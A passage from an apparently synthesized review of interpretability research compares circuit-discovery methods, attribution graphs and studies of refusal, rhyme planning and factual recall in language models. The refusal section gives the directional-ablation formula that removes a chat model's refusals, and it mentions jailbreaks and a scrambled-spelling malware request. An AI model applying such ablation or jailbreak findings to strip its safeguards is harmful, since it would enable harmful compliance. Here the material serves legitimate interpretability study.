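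The same division appeared for all six instructions, but with partly different components. Restoring 2,000 early neurons found for one instruction usually helped that instruction more than the others, so a single compliance switch looks unlikely. The evidence better supports a shared sequence of stages, although it comes from only six formatting rules. The term "routing" also describes what a head contributes but not the computation it performs.

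### Planning a rhyme

The best example of a constraint that shapes a whole line comes from Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked to complete a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The attribution graph shows that it chose candidate rhymes before writing the line, rather than looking for a rhyme only at the end. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break.

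Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the "rabbit" features, and the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they also added a feature for "green", the line ended in "green". In both cases the words leading up to the ending changed too, so the features affected more than the final token. This is much stronger evidence of planning than using a probe to decode the end word in advance, because it shows that the early representation influences what the model writes.

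A rhyme is unusually convenient to study because the plan is a single word at one position, and the researchers can see whether the model carries it out. Even so, they found planned-word features in only about half the poems they tried. In the other half, the model may have improvised, or the dictionary may have missed the plan. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* found that the much smaller Gemma-2-2B completes the same kind of poem by improvising, so not all models that can rhyme use this mechanism. Even where the explanation applies, it identifies the target word but does not fully show how the model builds a sensible sentence that reaches it.

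### One direction for refusal

Refusal seemed at first to have a much simpler explanation. Arditi, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed the difference between a chat model's average activity on harmful and harmless requests. Let r be that difference, scaled to length one. To ablate the direction, they replaced each activity vector x with

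x − (x · r) r

at every layer and token position. Chat models that had refused nearly all of a set of 100 harmful requests then complied with many of them. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. The direction therefore passed tests of both necessity and sufficiency.

According to the literature review in *Minionese*, a 2026 benchmark paper, Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that many different directions can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. They found that when a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards) stops a model from refusing a request, the model can still represent the request as harmful.

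*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of steering without explanation. The researchers computed 11 directions from different kinds of refusal. Some refusals were responses to requests involving crime or hate speech, while others were responses to questions that were incomplete or asked for something the model couldn't do. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, and some pairs were close to perpendicular.

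Yet steering along any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. As the researchers increased the strength, the model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, with a similar trade-off for every direction. A direction computed from incomplete questions could make the model refuse harmful requests. The directions differed mainly in how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing information.

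A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a later part of the model produces a refusal whenever w · x exceeds some threshold, where w is a fixed vector. Adding a direction r with strength α changes this quantity to

w · (x + αr) = w · x + α(w · r)

Any direction r for which w · r is positive will cause a refusal if α is large enough. Different directions can therefore work equally well, and a researcher can control the behaviour without knowing what normally raises w · x. Joad and colleagues don't propose this simplified model, but it fits their result.

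Their other experiments showed differences between kinds of refusal that steering hides. Ablating the safety direction largely stopped refusals of harmful requests, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. SAE features suggested that many kinds of refusal share a core, with other features specific to particular topics and styles. To explain refusal, researchers would have to identify which of these features a given request activates and why, and so predict which harmless requests the model will wrongly refuse. Knowing the steering direction lets them predict only that adding more of it will produce more refusals.

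### How perceived harm changes an answer

A note by Goel, Gurnee and colleagues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) comes closer to explaining a particular kind of refusal. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended to use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

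A feature that marks correct answers remained more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, so the model usually still distinguished the right answer from the wrong one. If the attention heads that normally select an answer had still favoured the right option, some later part of the model would have to be reversing the choice. But these heads often attended more to the wrong option, so the interference happened earlier.

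To find its source, the researchers broke the attention score into interactions between features. For each option, the two important terms are

score = (query: "answer needed" × key: "correct answer") + (query: "refuse and redirect" × key: "harm") + other terms

The first term is positive and increases attention to the right answer. The second is negative, 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. The refusal feature had almost no direct interaction with the "correct answer" feature. The refusal feature lowers attention to text that the model represents as harmful, and in these questions the right answer tends to be the harmful one.

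Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect, which supports the claim about where the interference occurs. Unlike the experiments with refusal directions, this study identifies what the refusal feature interacts with and rules out a plausible alternative. It also explains why the heads' attention shifts, which an attribution graph with frozen attention could not do.

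If harm features on the right answer cause the error, suppressing them there should correct it, but this did not work consistently. Increasing them on the wrong answer did raise accuracy, to 81%. The researchers suggest that the model's assessment of harm may be spread over many layers. They also found that the refusal feature interacts with error components that their dictionary doesn't explain. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

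It is also unclear whether the model is deliberately withholding answers. A model that reliably chose the wrong option would score close to zero, but this one scored 48.1%, about what guessing would produce. That score is consistent with two competing signals leaving the attention heads with no clear preference, although the average could hide consistent withholding on some questions. The base model still answered every question correctly when the user stated a harmful intention, so the effect appeared during later training. The researchers do not know which training examples produced it or whether the underlying mechanism already existed.

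## Experiments that apply one method to several tasks

A few research teams have run one method on several tasks. These experiments are the only direct comparisons between tasks, since case studies of single behaviours can't be used to rank the domains. The comparisons are narrow, because nearly all the tasks are short puzzles with a one-token answer.

### A benchmark with four tasks

Mueller and colleagues built their benchmark, MIB, around four tasks. The first is the name-completion task from the GPT-2 research described earlier, and the second is adding or subtracting numbers of up to two digits. In the third, the prompt states an object's colour, such as that a box is brown, and the model picks that colour from four lettered options, so the prompt contains everything the model needs. The fourth, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), consists of school science questions in the same format,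 divided into an easy set and a challenge set.

One of the benchmark's two tracks scores circuits. A method ranks the model's connections by importance, and the researchers use the ranking to build ten circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the connections. They measure each circuit's faithfulness by replacing everything outside it with activity from an alternative input. A method's distance is the area between the faithfulness curve and 1, so a perfect score is 0. Random circuits score about 0.7. The table shows the results for EAP-IG, the method that did best on average. It uses the model's gradients (how fast the output changes as internal activity changes) to estimate the separate effect of patching each connection, for all connections at once.

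| Task | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Arithmetic | – | – | – | 0.00 |
| Colour questions | – | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Science, easy | – | – | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Science, challenge | – | – | – | 0.22 |

In Llama-3.1, arithmetic did better than every multiple-choice task with all seven methods the team ran on that model. Differences in accuracy don't seem to explain the pattern. Llama-3.1 got only 69% of the name-completion items right, compared with 79% of the challenge questions, yet its name-completion circuits were much closer to the full model.

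The pattern is weaker evidence about the tasks than it looks. In Gemma-2, the colour and easy science questions scored as well as name completion. The team left Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 out of the arithmetic comparison because those models split numbers into digits, so the advantage of arithmetic was measured in only one model. The colour task also has only 260 questions, compared with about 75,000 arithmetic problems, so methods have much less data for ranking connections.

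The distance measure is also insensitive to differences between small circuits, because it gives equal weight to every circuit size, measured as a proportion of the model's connections. If a method's circuits failed completely with up to 1% of the connections and matched the model with 2% or more, its distance would be only about 0.015.

The science questions are a poor test of factual recall because their alternative inputs change the order or letters of the options but keep the question. Components that recall the science may therefore behave similarly on the original and alternative inputs, and a circuit can score well without them. The circuit mainly has to capture how the model picks the right letter.

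### Looking for intermediate results

MIB's other track tests whether researchers can find a particular intermediate result inside a model. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one. Researchers also run it on 30 + 47, which needs no carry, and copy the activity they think represents the carry from that run into the run on 17 + 25. If they are right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

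The best method, distributed alignment search, learns which directions in the model's activity to swap. At the best layer of Llama-3.1, it scored 93% for the position of the right option in the colour questions, 84% for the same position in the easy science questions, and 66% for the carry. On questions about cities, it scored 61% for the country, 66% for the language and 77% for the continent. In Gemma-2, it scored 37% for the carry, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance.

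Arithmetic, which had the best circuit scores in Llama-3.1, had one of the worst scores here. The most likely reason is that the models don't carry digits when they add. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, combines the last digit with a rough total. If so, the score is low because the experiment tested for the wrong procedure, and testing for a different intermediate result might give a much higher score.

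The percentages also have different baselines. Swapping the model's entire activity vector scored 69% for the option's position, 46% for the carry and 53% for the country. The learned directions added 24, 20 and 8 points respectively. Measured by this gain, the method located the carry almost as well as the option's position, and did worst on the country.

### Consistency and specificity

A circuit found for a task can score well on faithfulness without describing how the model does that task in particular. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) proposes two further tests. A circuit is consistent if the same parts matter on most examples of the task. It is specific if its parts matter more for that task than for others.

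They used six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic (such as "true and (false or true)"), name completion, the colour questions, and the two sets of science questions. They tested five models with roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters, using 1,000 examples of each task to find circuits and 200 more to test them. For each example, the top 10% of the model's parts formed that example's circuit. Parts that appeared in at least half of the example circuits formed the task's circuit. The two measures are then

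reuse = average share of an example's circuit that is also in the task's circuit

specificity gap = accuracy lost on a task after ablating its own circuit − average accuracy lost on it after ablating another task's circuit

Li and Subramani also measured necessity. They took the accuracy after ablating a random set of the same size and type as the circuit, subtracted the accuracy after ablating the circuit itself, and divided the difference by the full model's accuracy. Higher scores are better, unlike with the necessity score defined earlier.

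The researchers ran every experiment with whole components (attention heads and entire MLP layers) and again with single MLP neurons. They also used two attribution methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which computes gradients by different rules.

| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
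| Specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Component circuits were consistent but not specific to their tasks. With EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. Neuron circuits were task-specific but inconsistent. This difference remained when the researchers ablated circuits by replacing activity with its average instead of zero.

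Reuse is high partly because the components are large. Gemma-2 2B has only 234 components, 26 of which are MLP layers, so the top 10% is 24 components. Its EAP-IG circuits consisted almost entirely of MLP layers, and the circuits for name completion and Boolean logic were identical. An entire MLP layer contributes something to nearly every task, so the same layers should often appear in circuits for different tasks.

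Examples that share few neurons don't necessarily use separate mechanisms either. When Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with SAE features in Gemma-2 2B, 256 features recurred across the name-completion examples. Ablating all of them left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top features sharply reduced the probability of the right name. The researchers conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. The model could still be applying one procedure to different names.

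The choice of unit also changed how the tasks ranked. In Gemma-2 2B, reuse for addition was 4% with neurons but 41% with SAE features, the highest of any task. The other tasks ranked in nearly the same order with both units. With features, reuse was 29% for the colour questions, 22% for name completion, and between 2% and 5% for Boolean logic and the science questions.

Addition stood out in one other test. For each pair of tasks, the researchers separated the components found in both circuits from those found in only one. Ablating the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of the models' accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, ablating the exclusive components reduced accuracy on other tasks at least about as much as on the task itself. This fits the earlier finding by Kisako and colleagues that circuits for calculation are largely separate from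 those for language.

### Why Boolean logic scored badly

Boolean-logic circuits had low necessity with both components and neurons. Most of the models could barely do the task, which is a simpler reason for the low necessity than the task resisting explanation. Four of the five models got between 57% and 72% right, and guessing between "true" and "false" would get 50%.

The necessity score also has a lower ceiling on such a task. Suppose a model gets 66% right, ablating its circuit reduces it to guessing, and ablating a random set doesn't lower its accuracy. The circuit's necessity score is (0.66 − 0.50) / 0.66, or 0.24, even though the circuit accounts for everything the model could do beyond guessing. On addition, where guessing almost never works, losing all ability would give a score close to 1. Qwen3-4B got 88% of the Boolean problems right and would be a fairer test of whether the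 task itself is difficult to explain.

### The method can matter more than the task

Li and Subramani compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in either. When they used EAP-IG and RelP to find component circuits for the same task, the average overlap was 0.23. When they used only EAP-IG, on two different tasks, the overlap was 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected which components were in the circuit more than the choice of task did.

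This undermines any single-method ranking of domains by where their circuits lie or which components they contain. If a study found that recall circuits contain more MLP layers than instruction-following circuits, the difference could easily come from how its method scores MLP layers, unless another method gave the same result. Scores can also depend heavily on the method. Mean necessity for component circuits, for example, was 0.56 with EAP-IG and 0.11 with RelP.

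The two methods' results matched more closely on some scores than on the circuits themselves. In Gemma-2 2B, the correlation between the methods was 0.92 for reuse and 0.87 for the specificity gap. However, these correlations combine data from components, neurons and features, so they may mostly reflect the large differences between those types of unit rather than agreement about the tasks.

### Two heads for facts and two for comparing numbers

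EAP-IG and most similar methods need a carefully matched alternative input for every prompt. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) uses paraphrases instead. Its method, spectral circuit analysis, starts from 100 examples of a task, each worded in five ways. For each example, it averages the gradients of the loss with respect to the model's weights over the five wordings, which should cancel out effects of the wording. Within each layer, it then uses singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of the gradients. An attention head or MLP matrix ranks highly if it contributes strongly to those directions and its layer's gradients are similar across examples.

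Zhang and colleagues applied the method to 12 tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. In GPT-2 Small, they found nine units that contributed to every task, all of them attention heads in the first three layers. The more specialised heads were in later layers. They linked number comparison (choosing a number larger than one given earlier) to just two heads, and two factual recall tasks (naming a country's capital and naming a person's country) to another two.

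Each set of heads was tested by keeping only the part of the residual stream associated with it and measuring the rise in the logit difference. The number-comparison heads raised it by 0.32 and 0.40 on two versions of that task, which were 79.5 and 46.2 standard deviations above the effects of random sets of the same size. The recall heads' effects were 67.6 standard deviations above those of random sets on capitals and 119 on people's countries.

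Those figures are enormous because random heads have almost no effect, not because two heads account for most of the model's performance. The nine shared units raised the logit difference by 0.99 and 0.86 on number comparison, more than twice as much as the specialised heads. They also had a larger effect than the recall heads on both recall tasks. The paper's table of results lists one recall head, but its text describes two. The table also marks significant negative effects of the number-comparison heads on four other tasks, but the text reports none.

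The result for recall fits the case studies, but it concerns the attention heads that move a fact and does not explain how the early MLP layers store it.

### One task, several mechanisms

All these comparisons treat a task as a single thing to explain. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested that assumption in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They first mixed arithmetic with entity binding, in which a model reads that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and must then say what box D contains. In Llama-3.1 8B, a circuit found on arithmetic had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and a circuit found on entity binding had a faithfulness of 0.12 on arithmetic, so the model used different mechanisms for the two tasks. But a single circuit found on an even mixture scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as the separate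 circuits scored on their own tasks, which means that high faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit is one mechanism.

The team then made variants of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. For each pair of variants, they tested whether the circuit found on one still worked on the other.

| Task | Both directions work | One direction works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|
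| Name completion | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence copying | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs worked in both directions, but 101 came from entity binding, which therefore dominates the total. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but 0.27 on retrieving the eighth. Sequence copying, in which the model continues a pattern it has already seen, transferred every time. The arithmetic result comes from five pairs in one model.

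Rai and colleagues propose a method that records which connections matter on each example, clusters examples with similar records, and then finds a separate circuit for each cluster. In GPT-2, on a mixture of name-completion and sequence-copying examples, the method produced seven clusters, none of which mixed the two tasks. It also separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither variant's circuit transferred to the other, though the resulting circuits showed a clear division in only four. On the other pairs, it was not consistently better than splitting the examples at random, so it seems to detect large differences in mechanism but not subtle ones.

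*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) provides further evidence that name completion has several mechanisms. It traces the signals that cause each attention head to attend where it does, and reports that circuits for single prompts fall into well-defined clusters. The same heads receive different signals in different clusters, so a list of heads would not show the difference. Across prompts in different languages, models reused components but often with language-specific signals.

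### Several circuits, one mechanism

Different circuits can also do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied sequence copying in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Given "A B C D", some unrelated words and then "A B C", the model should continue with "D". The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data and extracted 75 circuits.

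Most of the variation between circuits came from the extraction process, since two circuits extracted from fresh samples of equally common words had an overlap of only 0.385, barely more than the 0.366 for circuits from different frequency bands. The circuits had looked specialised because, in the largest model, those found with rare words had about 3.2% of the model's connections, compared with 2.5% for the most common words.

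To check for real specialisation, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections that every condition shared and added those found in only one frequency band. They then calculated

transfer efficiency = average accuracy gain on the other conditions / accuracy gain on the original band

A value near 1 means the supposedly specialised connections help everywhere, and the models' values ranged from 0.81 to 0.97. In the four larger models, connections shared by most conditions alone recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. A smaller test on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. The team also trained small transformers to use two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference, so the lack of specialisation in copying is unlikely to be a failure of the tests.

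These results make the one-way transfers that Rai and colleagues found ambiguous evidence of a second mechanism. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found with rare words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, while circuits found with common words reached only 71.7% on rare ones. Yet there was no reliable sign of different mechanisms, and the rare-word circuits were simply larger. The seven pairs where circuits transferred in neither direction are much firmer evidence, and Rai and colleagues also consider them their strongest.

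Some researchers test a circuit by keeping only the connections it contains, while others keep every outgoing connection from any component in it. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the second, looser rule raised measured accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points, so a comparison between two domains would be invalid if it used a different rule for each.

### Uncertain predictions need more of the network

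The difficulty of a prediction may matter as well as the kind of task. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, measured how much of a model they needed to keep to reproduce its predictions on sentences from Wikipedia. They tested ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Starting from the final prediction and working backwards, their method repeatedly adds the connection that makes the largest relative contribution at the point where it arrives. They measured the remaining error as

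error = half the sum, over all tokens, of |full model's probability − partial model's probability|

Computation density is the area under the curve that plots error against the size of the partial model. A prediction that needs many connections has a high density.

About 0.1% of the connections were usually enough to recover the most likely token. Recovering 40% to 60% of the total probability took about 1%, and recovering more took far more connections. The share of connections needed was higher when the model was less certain of the next token, with an average correlation of 0.22 and a range of 0.04 to 0.37 across the models. It was also higher when the predicted token was a rare word. Inputs that required more connections in one model tended to require more in the others.

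A correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation, so uncertainty explains at most a small part of it. The method also measures the importance of connections by the size of their contributions rather than by patching them, so a better method might find smaller subnetworks. Comparisons of domains should still take uncertainty into account, because the problems in circuit studies often have one obvious answer, whereas open-ended writing allows many reasonable continuations. At a fixed circuit size, predictions in open-ended writing would probably score worse even if their mechanism were no more unusual. Kervadec and colleagues did not compare separate task domains, so their study can't show how large this effect would be.

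### Which differences hold up

The table lists the results that allow a comparison between tasks. The circuit distances (best is 0) and variable scores (best is 100%) come from Llama-3.1 8B, the feature reuse figures from Gemma-2 2B, and the numbers of specialised heads from GPT-2 Small. A dash means there is no comparable result.

| Task | Circuit distance | Variable located | Feature reuse | Specialised heads | Pairs that transfer both ways |
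|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.00 | 66% (carry) | 41% | – | 3 of 5 |
| Name completion | 0.00 | – | 22% | 6 | 3 of 21 |
| Colour questions | 0.14 | 93% (position) | 29% | – | – |
| Science questions | 0.11 easy, 0.22 challenge | 84% (position, easy) | 2–5% | – | – |
| Boolean logic | – | – | 2–5% | – | – |
| City and country facts | – | 61–77% | – | 1 or 2 | – |
| Number comparison | – | – | – | 2 | – |
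| Entity binding | – | – | – | – | 28 of 101 |
| Sequence copying | – | – | – | – | 9 of 9 |

The contrast between sequence copying and name completion is the most robust, having held across different methods, models and units of analysis. Two teams using different methods found that copying circuits transfer widely, in eight models in total. Name completion varied between prompts in all three models that Rai and colleagues tested, and studies of signals and SAE features also found that it varied.

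Arithmetic keeps its advantage over multiple-choice questions when the method changes, and the advantage holds for circuits of connections and for circuits of whole components. But the evidence comes from one model, and the advantage reverses when the goal is to locate an intermediate result. The finding that addition has its own components is based on an average over five small models.

None of these experiments shows that factual recall is harder to explain than arithmetic, though the case studies seem to suggest it is. Only the variable track scores both on the same scale, and its scores for city facts and for the carry in arithmetic were about the same. But no study in the group tested how the weights store facts, so the comparison leaves out the part of recall that Google DeepMind's team could not explain.

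The biggest gap in these studies is that none includes writing or running code, following instructions, refusing requests, or reasoning over several written steps. Two of the four domains, code and instruction following, therefore have no controlled comparison, and case studies are the only evidence that they resist explanation.

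## What attribution graphs reach in a production model

The controlled comparisons used short puzzles and open-weight models. Lindsey and colleagues instead applied one method, the attribution graph, to many kinds of behaviour in a single production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They didn't rank the domains, but the method's failures help explain why some tasks are harder for current tools than others.

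### How to build a graph

Ameisen and colleagues explain the procedure with a made-up organisation. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", an 18-layer research model completes the acronym with "DAG". To find out how, they first train a cross-layer transcoder, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest one they trained for Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active per token on average, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%.

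A transcoder is not accurate enough to replace the MLP layers outright. In the 18-layer model, the largest one gave the same top prediction as the original on only half of the test prompts, which excluded very easy predictions. The researchers therefore study one prompt at a time and add error nodes to make up the difference. They also freeze the attention patterns, and the scaling factors in the model's normalisation steps, at their values from the original run. Each feature's input (before the threshold that decides whether it activates) is then a simple sum:

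input to feature t = sum over all sources s of (activation of s × weight from s to t)

Each term is one connection in the graph. Its source s is a token, an earlier feature or an error node, and its weight combines all direct routes from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so an algorithm keeps only the nodes and connections that most influence the output. On one acronym prompt, the default setting kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness score of 0.70, while a setting that removed fewer nodes kept 236 and gave a score of 0.87. Removed nodes count as errors in both scores.

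People then group the remaining features by hand. In the "DAG" graph, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters here, so the researchers treat them as one group. The simplified diagram shows "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activating features for its own initial, and those features promoting "DAG".

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers test this hypothesis with perturbation experiments. For example, suppressing the original model's features for "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features that promote "DA", as the graph predicted. In a broader test on pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation.

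These tests are less demanding than they might seem. The researchers usually change several features at once, choose the range of layers where the change has the largest effect, and keep attention frozen. The procedure also guarantees some of the agreement within that range, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output. Predictions become much less accurate many layers after the intervention, which makes a graph's account of a long chain of steps less reliable than its account of a single step.

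### About a quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the successful cases, they say, the mechanisms they describe are only a small fraction of those in the model. According to Anthropic, it takes a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words.

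The estimate is informal. The method's developers chose the prompts and judged whether the insight was satisfying, and they say the figure is hard to quantify. The success rate on ordinary prompts would be lower if they favoured prompts they expected to work, and could be higher if they favoured unusually complicated behaviour.

The estimate also isn't broken down by domain, so it doesn't show whether graphs of arithmetic succeeded more often than graphs of refusals. The published examples don't show this either, because they are all successes. The estimate applies to one model, released in October 2024, and to a version of the method that could not explain attention. A newer model or an improved method could have a quite different success rate.

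### Why graphs fail

Ameisen and colleagues give worked examples of failure, which are more useful than the overall estimate for understanding differences between domains. The examples support a rough classification of failures into those caused by the task, the prompt and the tool, although Ameisen and colleagues don't divide them this way.

| Failure | Example | Main source of the problem |
|---|---|---|
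| The graph takes attention as given | Repeating a name, or choosing a lettered option | Tool |
| Error nodes hide the path | A request for malware with scrambled spelling | Prompt |
| The explanation depends on an inactive feature | Inventing an answer instead of admitting ignorance | Task |
| Features are too specific | No single feature for producing the word "during" | Tool |
| The graph is too complicated to summarise | Hundreds of nodes left after pruning | Task and tool |
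| The replacement uses a different mechanism | A chain of features that the transcoder merges into one step | Tool |

Haiku refused the malware request, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Lindsey and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder had probably seen little text of this kind in training. This failure is weak evidence that refusals in general are hard to trace, since they did trace refusals of other requests.

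An ordinary attribution graph shows only active features, so behaviour that depends on a feature being inactive is hard to explain. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default when it replies to a question. Features for familiar people and for questions with known answers suppress them. To explain why the model invented an answer, a researcher has to find out why the "can't answer" features were off, but tens of millions of other features are also inactive on any prompt. The researchers found the relevant ones by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented "Michael Batkin". The same difficulty should often arise in explaining why a model failed to refuse or ignored an instruction, but usually not in explaining how it got a sum right.

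Overly specific features make it hard to tell how widely an explanation applies. The researchers wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew. Two prompts can therefore appear to use different mechanisms just because the transcoder has split one concept into several features. Grouping features by hand helps, but the researchers have to redo it for each prompt.

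Each attribution graph explains one output token, so explaining a function or a long reply could require many graphs. The size of each graph depends partly on the task and partly on the transcoder, because a transcoder that splits one step into several features adds nodes.

Arithmetic may also seem clear partly because explanations of it are easy to check, which has little to do with how simple its mechanism is. For two-digit addition, the researchers could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 problems. The plots exposed mistakes they had made when labelling features from examples of ordinary text. They had labelled one feature as detecting totals that end in 5, but it detects additions of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. They expect such errors to be much worse among the dozens of slightly different features involved in refusal, where nobody can list all the inputs.

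### Explaining where attention goes

Frozen attention is the tool's most serious limitation because it can remove the central step from a graph. Suppose the prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt". Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph shows a direct connection from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word rather than another.

The same thing happens when Haiku is asked when the Second World War ended and given three lettered dates to choose from. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question, without showing how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. Ameisen and colleagues say this limitation made many of their graphs essentially useless.

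Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, introduced a partial solution. A head's attention score is a query multiplied by a key, so features that describe the two positions split it into pairs:

attention score = sum over all i and j of (aᵢ × bⱼ × mᵢⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i at the attending position, bⱼ is the activation of feature j at the position it may attend to, and mᵢⱼ is a number calculated from the head's weights. The largest terms show which pairs of features attracted or discouraged attention. The study of harmful multiple-choice questions described earlier used this kind of breakdown to find where refusal features interfered.

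The researchers also need to know which heads carried the information for each connection in the graph. This is difficult with transcoders because a connection can span many layers and pass through a different head at each one. In a model with ten heads per layer, a connection across five layers would have 11⁵ (161,051) possible routes, since it could also skip the heads at any layer. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer. Each connection then spans only one layer, so they can calculate each head's contribution separately.

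On the Aunt Sally prompt, the researchers found that some heads mark "Sally" as an aunt's name. Later heads attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys of the important heads, Haiku stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names instead. In the multiple-choice case, the relevant heads attend to text carrying "correct answer" features, and do so more strongly when the prompt calls for a choice. However, error nodes obscured much of how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

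The method also produced an unexpected result. When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads attend to "banana" if the stated colour fits, and others do so if it doesn't. The model did not seem to recall the fruit's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the queries of these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23, apparently without the model first calculating the sum. With attention frozen, a researcher could easily have assumed that the model works out the answer first and then compares.

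These examples suggest that tasks which depend on finding the right item in a prompt are easier to explain than they had seemed. However, positions compete for a head's attention, so explaining why it attends to one may require explaining why it doesn't attend to the others, and the researchers still have to look for such effects by hand. Using SAEs also means that effects through the MLP layers are no longer linear and that an explanation may hold only for the prompt in question.

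### What the scores measure

Freezing attention doesn't lower completeness or replacement scores, which seem to offer a more objective way to judge graphs. Only errors in reproducing the MLP outputs create error nodes, so a graph that merely connects "Sally" to "Sally" could score very well.

The scores also depend on how a transcoder arranges the steps. Shorter paths could account for nearly all of the rise in replacement, from 0.37 to 0.61, that Ameisen and colleagues obtained by switching to a cross-layer transcoder. In another comparison, the average path was 3.7 steps long with separate transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer one. If each step kept a share of the influence equal to the completeness score, replacement would be about

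0.78^3.7 = 0.40 and 0.80^2.3 = 0.60

This is only a rough check, because the path lengths and scores come from different prompts. Shorter paths are easier to read, but they can misrepresent the model. On a prompt about capital cities, separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly reinforcing one another, while the cross-layer version showed no such reinforcement. If the features do reinforce one another in the original model, the higher-scoring graph is less faithful to it.

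Zhuo and colleagues compared four cross-layer transcoder designs on the same 100 prompts in Qwen3-8B-Base. The designs differ in the rule that determines which features stay active.

| How the design limits active features | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for missing a target number | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Fixed number in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
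| Fixed total for a batch of text | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Fixed total for each token, shared among layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The design with the worst reconstruction came second on both scores. Zhuo and colleagues attribute its replacement score to its larger number of active features, which give influence more paths around error nodes. A person also has more features to read, so a graph with a slightly higher score could be harder to understand.

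Averages also hide differences between layers. When every layer had the same number of active features, unexplained variance was roughly 5% to 12% in the first few layers but over 40% in layers 15 to 19 of 36. In Haiku's graphs, the more abstract features tend to be in the middle layers. If Qwen is similar, the transcoder is least accurate in the layers where the most interesting computation may happen.

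The scores don't show how domains compare either, because Zhuo and colleagues report one average across prompts drawn from ordinary text, written reasoning and instruction data. They also left out prompts in which the answer had already appeared, which excludes simple copying tasks like the Aunt Sally example.

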